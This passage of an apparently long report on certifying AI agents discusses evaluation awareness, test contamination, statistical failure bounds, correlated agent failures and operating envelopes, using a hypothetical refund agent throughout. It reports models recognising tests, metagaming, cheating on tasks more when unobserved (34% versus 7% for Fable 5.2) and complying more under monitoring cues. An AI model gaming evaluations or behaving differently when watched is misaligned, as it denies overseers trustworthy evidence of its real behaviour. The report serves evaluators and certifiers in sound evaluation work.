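| Source of the conversation | Model calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
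|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests built from real use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Private coding test | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| Private question set | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

When asked, the model identified almost every conventional test as a test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Yet its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of the tests for covert misbehaviour. If an evaluator searches the reasoning for the word "test" and finds nothing, the model may still have recognised that it was being tested.

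Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look there for signals that distinguish tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six openly available models. At the layer of each model where the signal was clearest, it separated test prompts from real chats with an AUC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise reports that different measures of awareness are barely correlated. A certifier who reads that a model has "low evaluation awareness" should ask which measure the vendor used.

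Newer models tend to show more evaluation awareness, whatever the measure. In its June 2026 system card, the report that accompanied Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The trend extends beyond American companies. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing group Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

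The post by cheema examines the system card for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, internal signals of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour than a count of how often a model mentions tests. However, according to the post, the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

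### Changes in behaviour

Researchers study whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by changing what the model is told or altering its internal signals. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task and did so in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

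The author ran this experiment in a couple of days, chose the change that had looked most telling in earlier work, and calls the results very tentative. Still, the results suggest that a certifier can't assume a change found to have no effect on one version of a model will have no effect on the next. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in the environments built as traps, but it did cheat on a separate task whose flaws were accidental.

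*Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar effect in several models. It measured how much a model's own values biased its answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all of the models tested. A vendor who tested with the note would report much less bias than users would see without it.

Anthropic's researchers have also suppressed internal signals linked to testing and monitoring in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the model's system card. The model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, though its deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less often than two earlier models with their signals intact. Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5, that awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects", fits this result better than it fits the drop from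 34% to 7%.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised that it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings. The rate was 22.8% where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones and that six models are a small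 sample.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which mentions of testing had little causal effect on the behaviour of open models, and two others in which awareness of testing made models refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. On this evidence, a certifier has no general correction to apply and cannot assume that tests make a system look better than it is. The certifier has to measure the effect in an experiment on the system being certified.

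### Tuning to a test and leaked answers

A developer can fit a product to a test without meaning to deceive anyone, simply by finding failures, training the model on similar cases and seeing the score improve. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* quotes a system card in which Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, including one that appeared in Sonnet 4.5's own system card. The score on those tests would rise whether the training improved the model's behaviour everywhere or only in situations that look like the honeypots.

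A certifier therefore needs to know whether a test was written before or after training. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training the model. The refund agent's vendor could create the same problem on a smaller scale if the agent failed its first assessment and the vendor adjusted its instructions until it passed the same 5,000 scenarios. The second result would mainly show that the vendor had fixed the agent's behavior in those scenarios, so the evaluator would need new ones.

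Test items can also enter a model's training data by accident, when someone publishes them online and a developer collects the page with millions of others. Engineers call this contamination. The model may then answer from memory, so its score no longer shows how it would handle a new case of the same difficulty.

Answers can also leak during a test if the model can search the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 as several agents working together on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and found 11 unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could make this correction because web searches leave a record, whereas an answer memorised in training may leave no trace in the transcript.

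Keeping the questions secret may not be enough. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers further trained models on invented documents that described how evaluations are designed. The models then did better on safety tests, without mentioning in their reasoning that they were being tested.

### Tests built from real use

If a model recognises invented conversations as tests, an evaluator can start from real ones. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these altered conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations.

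The method also produces a forecast that the developer can check after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the live results. They predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when the live rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the rates had not changed.

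The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

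This evidence comes from about 1.3 million conversations, but its coverage of enterprise work is limited. The researchers left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and every conversation with an attached file. The refund agent failed most often on messages with attached documents.

Agents pose a further difficulty because a replay cannot safely use the real tools. If the evaluator replayed last month's disputes with the live refund tool, the agent would pay customers a second time. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions at OpenAI, then asked a model to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had little information. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only services, that rose to 49.5%,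 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That degree of realism may not last. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the conversation is real, and that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Some tests will look suspicious however well the evaluator builds them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

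Replays also miss rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Developers hold the best records, which puts outside evaluators at a disadvantage. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. A certifier of the refund agent could instead ask the retailer for records, if the retailer already runs an earlier version of the agent or has logs from its human staff.

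### Hidden tests, unannounced tests and field measurement

A hidden test set, which the vendor has never seen, prevents the vendor from tuning the model to particular items and keeps those items out of training data. It does little to stop the model from detecting that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's two private tests almost as reliably as the public ones. The set also becomes less secret each time it is used. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question, so the evaluator needs a contractual promise that the vendor will not keep the questions or train on them.

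Unannounced tests make it harder for a vendor to prepare a special configuration for them. Regulators turned to less predictable testing after the Volkswagen case. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported that, within a week of the notice, the EPA told carmakers it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices. The European Union later made road measurements part of approving new cars.

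The evaluator could test the refund agent by sending messages through the retailer's ordinary customer channel, with the retailer's consent but without telling the vendor when. The agent would then run in its live configuration. It might still detect the test if the made-up customers had no purchase history or all wrote in the same polished style.

In field measurement, reviewers take a random sample of live conversations, rather than conversations with invented customers, and check each refund against the retailer's policy. If the live failure rate for disputed refunds were 3% instead of 1%, as supposed earlier, a sample of 1,000 disputed-refund conversations would contain about 30 unauthorised payments rather than 10. That would reveal a problem that 80,000 more laboratory scenarios had missed. By the time reviewers find a failure, however, the retailer has already lost the money, so field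 measurement suits frequent, inexpensive mistakes better than rare, disastrous ones.

The reviewers should also avoid signalling to the agent which conversations they will read. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 10 models a rule to follow and a cue that their answers might or might not be monitored. The models followed the rule more often under the monitoring cue, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. If the retailer adds a monitoring notice only to the sampled conversations, the sample no longer represents the rest.

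### What a certifier should record

For each group of tests, the certifier should record where the requests came from, when they were written or collected, and what they left out. It should also record whether the vendor had seen the requests or trained on similar ones, and whether they were public before the model's training ended. Finally, it should list every visible difference between the test and live systems, such as simulated tools, empty customer accounts or a missing order history.

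Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores next to safety results. The record should name the awareness measure and also give the score for real conversations, because a model that labels 5% of tests as tests may label 5% of real conversations the same way. It is more useful to run the same scenarios with and without a line identifying them as a test and report both failure rates. A large difference in either direction would show that the result depends on whether the model takes the scenario to be a test. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that testing doesn't affect the model's behaviour if the model had recognised the tests without the line.

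These entries apply to one model version and should be dated, since a replacement may recognise tests that its predecessor did not. Where awareness of testing is high and nobody has measured its effect, the certifier can also decline to certify the property. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading Anthropic model because the model's outputs so often mentioned testing that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

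## What a passed test can and cannot establish

Suppose that the refund agent behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test, that the retailer runs exactly the configuration the evaluator tested, and that the evaluator picked the 5,000 scenarios at random from the retailer's real workload. The agent disclosed another customer's data in none of them. Even then, the result shows only that disclosures are rarer than a certain rate, with some stated confidence, and not that the agent never discloses data.

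### A clean result on a random sample

Let p be the chance that the agent discloses another customer's data on a random request. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance of getting through n of them without a disclosure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

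The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. For n = 5,000, the bound is 0.06%. An agent with that failure rate would disclose someone's data about 60 times in a month of 100,000 requests, yet would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 5,000 tests.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The 95% describes the method, which would clear an agent with a rate above 0.06% less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this agent's rate is below 0.06%. The bound also depends heavily on the confidence level, and the same clean run gives a bound of about 92 disclosures a month at 99% confidence and 14 at 50%. A single disclosure in the tests would have raised the 95% bound from 60 a month to about 95.

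The evaluator's mix of scenarios did not match the retailer's workload. But if the scenarios of each kind are a random sample of requests of that kind, the evaluator can still calculate a separate bound for each kind.

| Kind of request | Clean tests | Upper bound on the disclosure rate (95%) | Disclosures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine queries | 4,000 | 0.075% | 45 |
| Disputed refunds | 800 | 0.37% | 75 |
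| Messages with attached documents | 200 | 1.5% | 223 |
| Messages in other languages | 0 | 100% | 5,000 |

Adding up the last column would be too pessimistic, because an agent at its limit for all three tested kinds would have had only a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing every test. But the 200 document scenarios allow for many more disclosures than the headline figure of 5,000 tests suggests.

Testing cannot practically establish very low disclosure rates. To show that the agent discloses data in no more than one request in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million trials without a disclosure. That is 600 times as many as it ran, and as many requests as the retailer receives in two and a half years.

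*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

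The numbers are worse for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that fails on one ten-hour mission in a billion. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that if a system has run for some period without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion about its failure rate should believe there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. For the refund agent, 5,000 requests without a disclosure would leave an even chance of a disclosure in the next 5,000, which the retailer receives in about a day and a half.

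An observer may have reasons to expect better, for instance if the order-lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's records. Much of the confidence then comes from knowing how the tool works. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an observer wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

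Jones (2025) quotes Strigini defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list. Strigini notes that their calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". The calculation also requires trials that are random and independent, which an evaluator's scenarios can easily fail to be.

### Scenarios chosen to cause failures

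Evaluators often write adversarial scenarios, which are designed to make the system fail. Suppose testers try 500 ways to trick the refund agent into revealing another customer's data, and 25 of them work. The 5% failure rate describes the testers' list of tricks. If only 10 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly requests are attempts of this kind, and they succeed equally often, the agent will make one such disclosure every two months on average, a failure rate per request 10,000 times lower than in the test.

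A test can also understate the risk. Suppose the agent resists all 500 tricks, for a perfect adversarial score, but confuses customers who share a name, which no tester thought to try. If this causes a disclosure in one request in a thousand, the retailer has 100 disclosures a month.

A software system that survives hard tests may still be unsafe in easier conditions. Physical structures are often more predictable, since a beam that holds twice the normal load will hold the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this kind of continuity. Its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. They therefore see "stress testing" of software mainly as an aid to finding bugs, and only secondarily, if at all, as a measurement of dependability.

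An evaluator cannot estimate how often a system will fail in use by multiplying an adversarial test result by the current number of attacks. If someone publishes an attack that works, many more people will try it within a month. The result shows only how many working attacks, if any, testers found with a given amount of skill, time and access. A buyer worried about fraud may still find this more useful than an average failure rate across ordinary customers.

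### Near-duplicate scenarios

The formula counts trials, but two nearly identical scenarios provide little more evidence than one. Suppose the evaluator produced its 5,000 scenarios from 250 templates, with 20 versions of each that changed only the customer's name, the product and the price. If the agent handles all versions of a template the same way, the test has only 250 independent trials. The upper bound then rises from 0.06% to 1.2%, or from 60 disclosures a month to about 1,200.

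The truth is usually between these extremes. Statisticians account for the loss by dividing the number of trials by a *design effect*. For groups of m similar scenarios, it is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). With 20 versions per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 5,000 scenarios then count as about 476 independent ones, and the bound is about 630 disclosures a month.

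The loss need not be large. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured a design effect of between 1.00 and 1.16 in their tests of agents on computer-generated retail and financial tasks. At 1.16, the refund agent's bound would rise only from 60 to about 70 a month. But this evaluator's generators and agents are different, so it would have to measure its own design effect. It can't do this for disclosures from a run that had none, because it can't see whether they cluster in particular templates. The evaluator could look instead at the 22 unauthorised refunds. If most came from two or three templates, it would have reason to doubt using the full count of 5,000 for disclosures too.

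### Components that fail together

Independence matters again when a vendor adds a second agent to check the first. The refund agent wrongly pays 1% of disputed refunds, which is 200 a month. Suppose a second agent must approve each payment, and tests show that it also makes the wrong decision on 1% of disputes. Multiplying the two rates gives one wrong payment in 10,000 disputes, or two a month. The multiplication is valid only if the second agent is no more likely to be wrong on the disputes that the first one gets wrong.

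Butler and Finelli showed how much can depend on assuming that programs fail independently. They imagined three separately written programs, each failing once in a million executions, with disagreements settled by vote. At one execution per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but it could be anything from zero to about 1% if they don't. Testing cannot easily show whether they do, because showing that joint failures are extremely rare takes the same impossibly long test as showing that any other failure is. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect joint failures even when separate teams write the programs. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input is a sign that another may fail on it too.

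Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption for language models. They fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance, then ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. The tasks included applying refund policies, enforcing limits on promotions and checking transactions against watchlists. Ordinary code scored every result, so no grading model could introduce errors.

The first agent always used Mistral Small. The second used the same model for 6,000 tasks, a smaller model from the same company for another 6,000, and a Google model for the rest. When both used Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the 2,418 tasks where at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177 (90.0%).

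A handoff could produce some of this overlap by itself, since bad work from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. The researchers also tested arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's output. Two agents with the same model still shared about 83% of their failures. Using a different model for one agent reduced the association in every arrangement but did not remove it. Whether the two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference, although the researchers had predicted it would.

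These small models failed on more than a third of their tasks. A product ready for certification should fail much less often, and the overlap might be quite different. If it were still 90%, the reviewer would miss about 189 of the refund agent's 200 wrong payments each month instead of two. A vendor who wants credit for a second agent should test the pair together on the same disputes.

Testing every pair of agents is not always enough to establish how a larger system will perform. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two hypothetical systems of three agents. In both, each agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%, but all three succeed together on 39.2% of tasks in one system and 33.0% in the other. Evaluators who measure only single agents and pairs cannot tell which system they have, however many tasks they run. If they use a standard statistical model to estimate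 the three-agent rate, more data can make the result more misleading, because the margin of error shrinks even though the estimate may be wrong.

### When safe and unsafe agents produce the same transcripts

Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes a more general argument of this form. The argument concerns evaluators who judge an agent only by its behaviour, and it rests on four premises.

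1. The evaluator decides from transcripts, the records of what the agent received and did during the tests.
2. The claim is about use. It states that the agent's risk of failure in deployment is no higher than some limit.
3. Some situations that occur in use can never occur in the tests, and failures there would be enough to break the limit. Liu calls this set of situations B.
4. Nothing that the evaluator knows about the agent rules out different behaviour in B.

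By the fourth premise, for any safe agent there could be another that behaves identically in every situation the tests can reach but fails in B. The two agents produce any given set of transcripts with the same probability. Any rule that certifies the safe agent 95% of the time will therefore also certify the unsafe one 95% of the time, no matter how many more tests of the same kind the evaluator runs.

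For the refund agent, B could be messages in languages other than English. Suppose one version follows the refund policy in every language, while another follows it in English but pays anyone who asks in any other language. Both would give the same results on the evaluator's 5,000 English scenarios, yet the second could make up to 5,000 unauthorised payments a month. Volkswagen's cars showed that such a pair can exist in practice. If an agent recognises every test, B may include almost all of its real work.

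The argument shows that the unsafe agent is possible, but not how likely a real agent is to be like it. A certifier may have good reason to expect an agent that follows the policy in English to follow it in Polish. That reason has to come from other evidence, such as research on how similar models behave across languages, because the English transcripts would be the same whether or not the agent followed the policy in Polish. Liu calls a premise that connects tests to use in this way a *bridge assumption*. The last of the four premises seems the easiest to challenge in practice. For example, if the refund tool itself rejects payments above $200, an agent that pays $5,000 to Polish speakers is no longer possible.

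When tests can reach B but rarely do, an evaluator needs many of them to detect an unsafe agent. Liu shows that if each test has a probability ε of reaching B, a reasonable chance of detection takes on the order of 1/ε tests. Suppose the dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 runs. The chance that 5,000 runs all miss it is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%. The evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, and more to see a failure if the agent fails only some of the time in that situation. If the situation is equally frequent in use, the retailer would meet it about ten times a month.

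The probability ε depends on the tests, however, so the evaluator can raise it by writing scenarios that target the dangerous situation. This makes adversarial testing valuable, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and its pass rate is a poor guide to how the system behaves in ordinary use.

### Certifying a failure rate within an agreed domain

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, are more optimistic about what tests can certify. They complain that laws such as the EU AI Act require safety without stating how often a system may fail, and they propose a two-stage procedure. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the domain of inputs it applies to. Then an assessor samples from that domain and calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

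The procedure has three advantages. The authority has to decide publicly how much risk is acceptable before anyone sees the results. Anyone can repeat the test on the same terms and overturn the certificate, which is hard to do with a certificate based on paperwork. The amount of testing is manageable when the allowed failure rate is moderate. If the authority allowed one disclosure per thousand requests, about 3,000 properly random trials with no disclosures would be enough.

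In a more demanding statistical method, the assessor makes many small changes to an input and records the highest confidence score the system gives any wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the assessor can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The assessor then averages these estimates over many inputs and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

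Levy and Perl report that, on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, such estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. But for language models, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution when the changes are typing errors. In one such experiment, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

Their worked example is an automatic braking system, presented as a proof of concept rather than a test of a real product. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. That limit looks unrealistic for this method, because bringing Hoeffding's margin of error down to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion samples. The zero-failure formula would take about 4.6 billion, which still runs into the problem that Butler and Finelli described. *Software Reliability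 and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Levy and Perl largely agree with Liu on the role of the domain. They describe their bounds as "strictly confined" to the agreed domain, and consider a certified rate invalid if conditions in use change materially. They also concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system, which is Liu's rare case. Liu accepts that behavioural tests can estimate risk for the distribution they cover.

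*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a safeguard that blocks an agent's actions when they look too risky. It shows how to set the safeguard's threshold so that the average rate of unsafe episodes stays below a chosen limit. The proof holds whatever the episodes look like, but it assumes that test and live episodes are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any of the probabilities. An evaluator whose tests contained no messages in other languages could not claim exchangeability for the retailer's workload.

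The remaining disagreement is about when a result for the domain can serve as a certificate for use. Levy and Perl call their result a safety guarantee in advance of deployment. They rely on a monitor in the running system to detect inputs from outside the domain and switch to a safe fallback. Liu would not call the test results a deployment certificate until something had linked the tested situations to the real ones.

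A monitor could provide part of that link, but it works better for some systems than others. A braking system's designers can describe glare or a scratched lens fairly precisely and check for them. For the refund agent, a monitor could detect a message in Polish and pass it to a person. An English conversation that has drifted, over 20 messages and two altered order records, into a situation unlike anything in the tests would be much harder to detect. The certificate would then depend on how often the monitor misses such conversations, so the evaluator would have to measure that too.

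## Describing in words where a system may be used

A monitor can detect that a system has left its agreed domain only if someone has written down the domain's limits. Engineers of automated vehicles have written such descriptions for about a decade, and several proposals for assessing AI systems borrow from those descriptions. The method suits some parts of the refund agent better than others, because a limit on what a customer might say is much harder to set than a limit on the rainfall a vehicle may drive in.

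### The operational design domain

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". The term comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an engineering association's standard vocabulary for driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's standards body, reproduces the definition. The conditions can include the environment, the place, the time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Because an ODD describes what the engineers intended, a vehicle can have a broad ODD and still drive badly within it.

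The International Organization for Standardization's standard 34503 (ISO, 2023) arranges these conditions in a hierarchy. Its top-level categories are scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each category divides further. For example, environmental conditions include weather, which includes rainfall. An ODD can include some values, exclude others, and allow the rest only under stated conditions.

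A draft of the standard (ISO, 2022) shows how precise these limits can be. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, its ODD has to state that limit, for example less than 2.5 mm per hour. A conditional limit might set the top speed at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The manufacturer could also permit heavy rain for up to two minutes. Naming a broad attribute without further detail includes everything in that category, so a manufacturer that permits "rain" has also permitted cloudbursts.

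ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions in which a vehicle will work. In the refund example, the vendor would describe the ODD, the retailer would describe the target domain, and they would compare the two before the agent went live. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so it asks for an objective boundary and a vehicle that can respond safely when it crosses that boundary.

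SAE International's *J3016* (2016) calls this response the *fallback*. Either someone or something takes over the driving, or the vehicle reaches a *minimal risk condition*, for example by stopping at the roadside. A level 3 system drives the vehicle but relies on a person as backup, and it prompts that person to intervene if it cannot manage the fallback alone. The ISO draft also allows a degraded mode with reduced capability, and recommends forecasting an exit early enough to act on it. University of York guidance calls for evidence that the vehicle drives safely under the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold and then reaches a safe state.

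The refund agent could hand the conversation to an employee, end it without paying a refund, or keep answering questions with the refund tool switched off. Stopping is easier for the agent than for a car in the fast lane, although the customer may be annoyed at having to wait.

### From vehicles to AI in general

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed writing operational design domains (ODDs) for all AI systems. She objected that most audits of algorithms covered a system's general properties but not where it would be used. She argued that general-purpose models have so many possible applications that evaluating their safety this way is intractable. She compared this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying "generic" vehicles for all domains.

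Road layouts and weather don't help much in describing a chatbot, so Khlaaf replaced them with five categories. The last column of the table applies these categories to the refund agent.

| Category | Some of Khlaaf's examples | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Health, law, finance, commerce | Retail customer service |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, human reviewers | Customers, and the employees who take over from the agent |
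| Vector, the part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, input data, the model, interfaces | Attached documents and order records |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, language | Customers who write in other languages |
| Assets | Data, money, computing power | Refund money and customers' personal data |

An assessor works through the categories and considers what hazards could arise from their interaction. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups, so it is more likely to miss a cancer on non-white skin. The entry records the domain (health), the vector (training data) and the protected characteristic (race), which makes the hazard harder to overlook than it would be in a general accuracy test.

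Her categories seem better suited to finding hazards than to setting boundaries. A hospital could hardly exclude patients by race the way a carmaker excludes snow from an ODD. The refund agent has a milder version of this problem. Restricting it to English would bring the declared region closer to the tested one, but about 5,000 messages a month would then have to be handled another way. Khlaaf also leaves the probability of each hazard to other research, so an assessor who has completed her table knows what to test but not how often each hazard will occur.

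In its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed a description better suited to agents, called an *operating envelope*. It covers the users, data, tools, actions, limits and approvals mentioned earlier, as well as the system's purpose, where the system runs, which counterparties it deals with, how the organisation monitors it and when it must pass a case to someone else. If a change would take the system outside this envelope, AIUC wants the organisation to reconsider the deployment before expanding its use.

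An ODD records the conditions engineers designed a system for, while an operating envelope records the conditions somebody authorised it for. The refund agent was authorised to work in languages it was not tested in, so its operating envelope includes them. The definition of an operating envelope is also only a proposed glossary entry, with no hierarchy or format for writing limits, so a company that had written three lines and one that had written thirty pages could both claim to have one.

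### The refund agent's envelope

The retailer's envelope might look like the table below. The $200 limit and the permission to write in any language were given earlier, and the other entries are plausible additions. The last column lists a few values of each attribute for the evaluator to test.

| Attribute | Permitted | Limit or exclusion | Values to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers, with or without an account | No suppliers or staff | Account holder; guest with an order number |
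| Languages | Any | None | English; Spanish; Polish; Arabic |
| Request types | Questions about orders, and refund requests | No invoices or legal claims | Delivery question; missing parcel; damaged goods; late return |
| Document types | Photographs and PDF receipts | No other files | None; photograph; PDF |
| Tools | Order lookup and refund tool | No other tools | Both work; lookup fails; refund tool fails |
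| Amounts | Up to $200 per refund | An employee handles larger refunds | $20; $200; $201 |
| Data | Refund policy and the customer's own orders | No other customers' records | Complete record; missing entry; duplicate entry |
| Approvals | None needed up to $200 | An employee must approve anything larger | If asked, the employee approves; refuses; does not answer |
| Session length | Up to 20 messages | An employee then takes over | 1 message; 20; 21 |

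ISO recommends testing scenarios inside, outside and at the boundary of an ODD, so some test values lie on or just beyond a limit. At $200 the agent may pay the refund, and at $201 it should pass the request on. A $20 refund shouldn't depend on the employee's response, so the agent makes a mistake if it waits for approval.

The session limit corresponds to one part of the *autonomy envelope* that Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The envelope specifies how autonomous the agent is, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. It can shrink as conditions change. In their example, a service robot on its way to a patient may use a poorly lit corridor only below a certain speed, and may not enter a room during a clinical procedure. The retailer could similarly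 reduce the 20-message limit to five when the order record contains a contradiction.

The table omits two items on AIUC's list. It doesn't limit the total the agent may refund in a day, so the agent could make a hundred payments of $200 without breaking a rule. It also doesn't name the counterparty. Unless the refund tool always pays the card the customer originally used, someone might persuade the agent to send the money elsewhere.

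### Choosing among the combinations

Even this short description produces more combinations than the evaluator can test. The first three attributes have 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, the first six have 864, and all nine have 23,328. If each of the evaluator's 5,000 scenarios tested a different combination, they would cover about 21% of the 23,328. Adding a tenth attribute with three values would triple the number of combinations.

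Software testers often deal with this by using *pairwise coverage*. They choose scenarios so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. For instance, two languages, two kinds of attachment and two amounts make eight combinations, but these four scenarios cover every pair:

| Scenario | Language | Attachment | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | None | $20 |
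| 2 | English | Photograph | $201 |
| 3 | Polish | None | $201 |
| 4 | Polish | Photograph | $20 |

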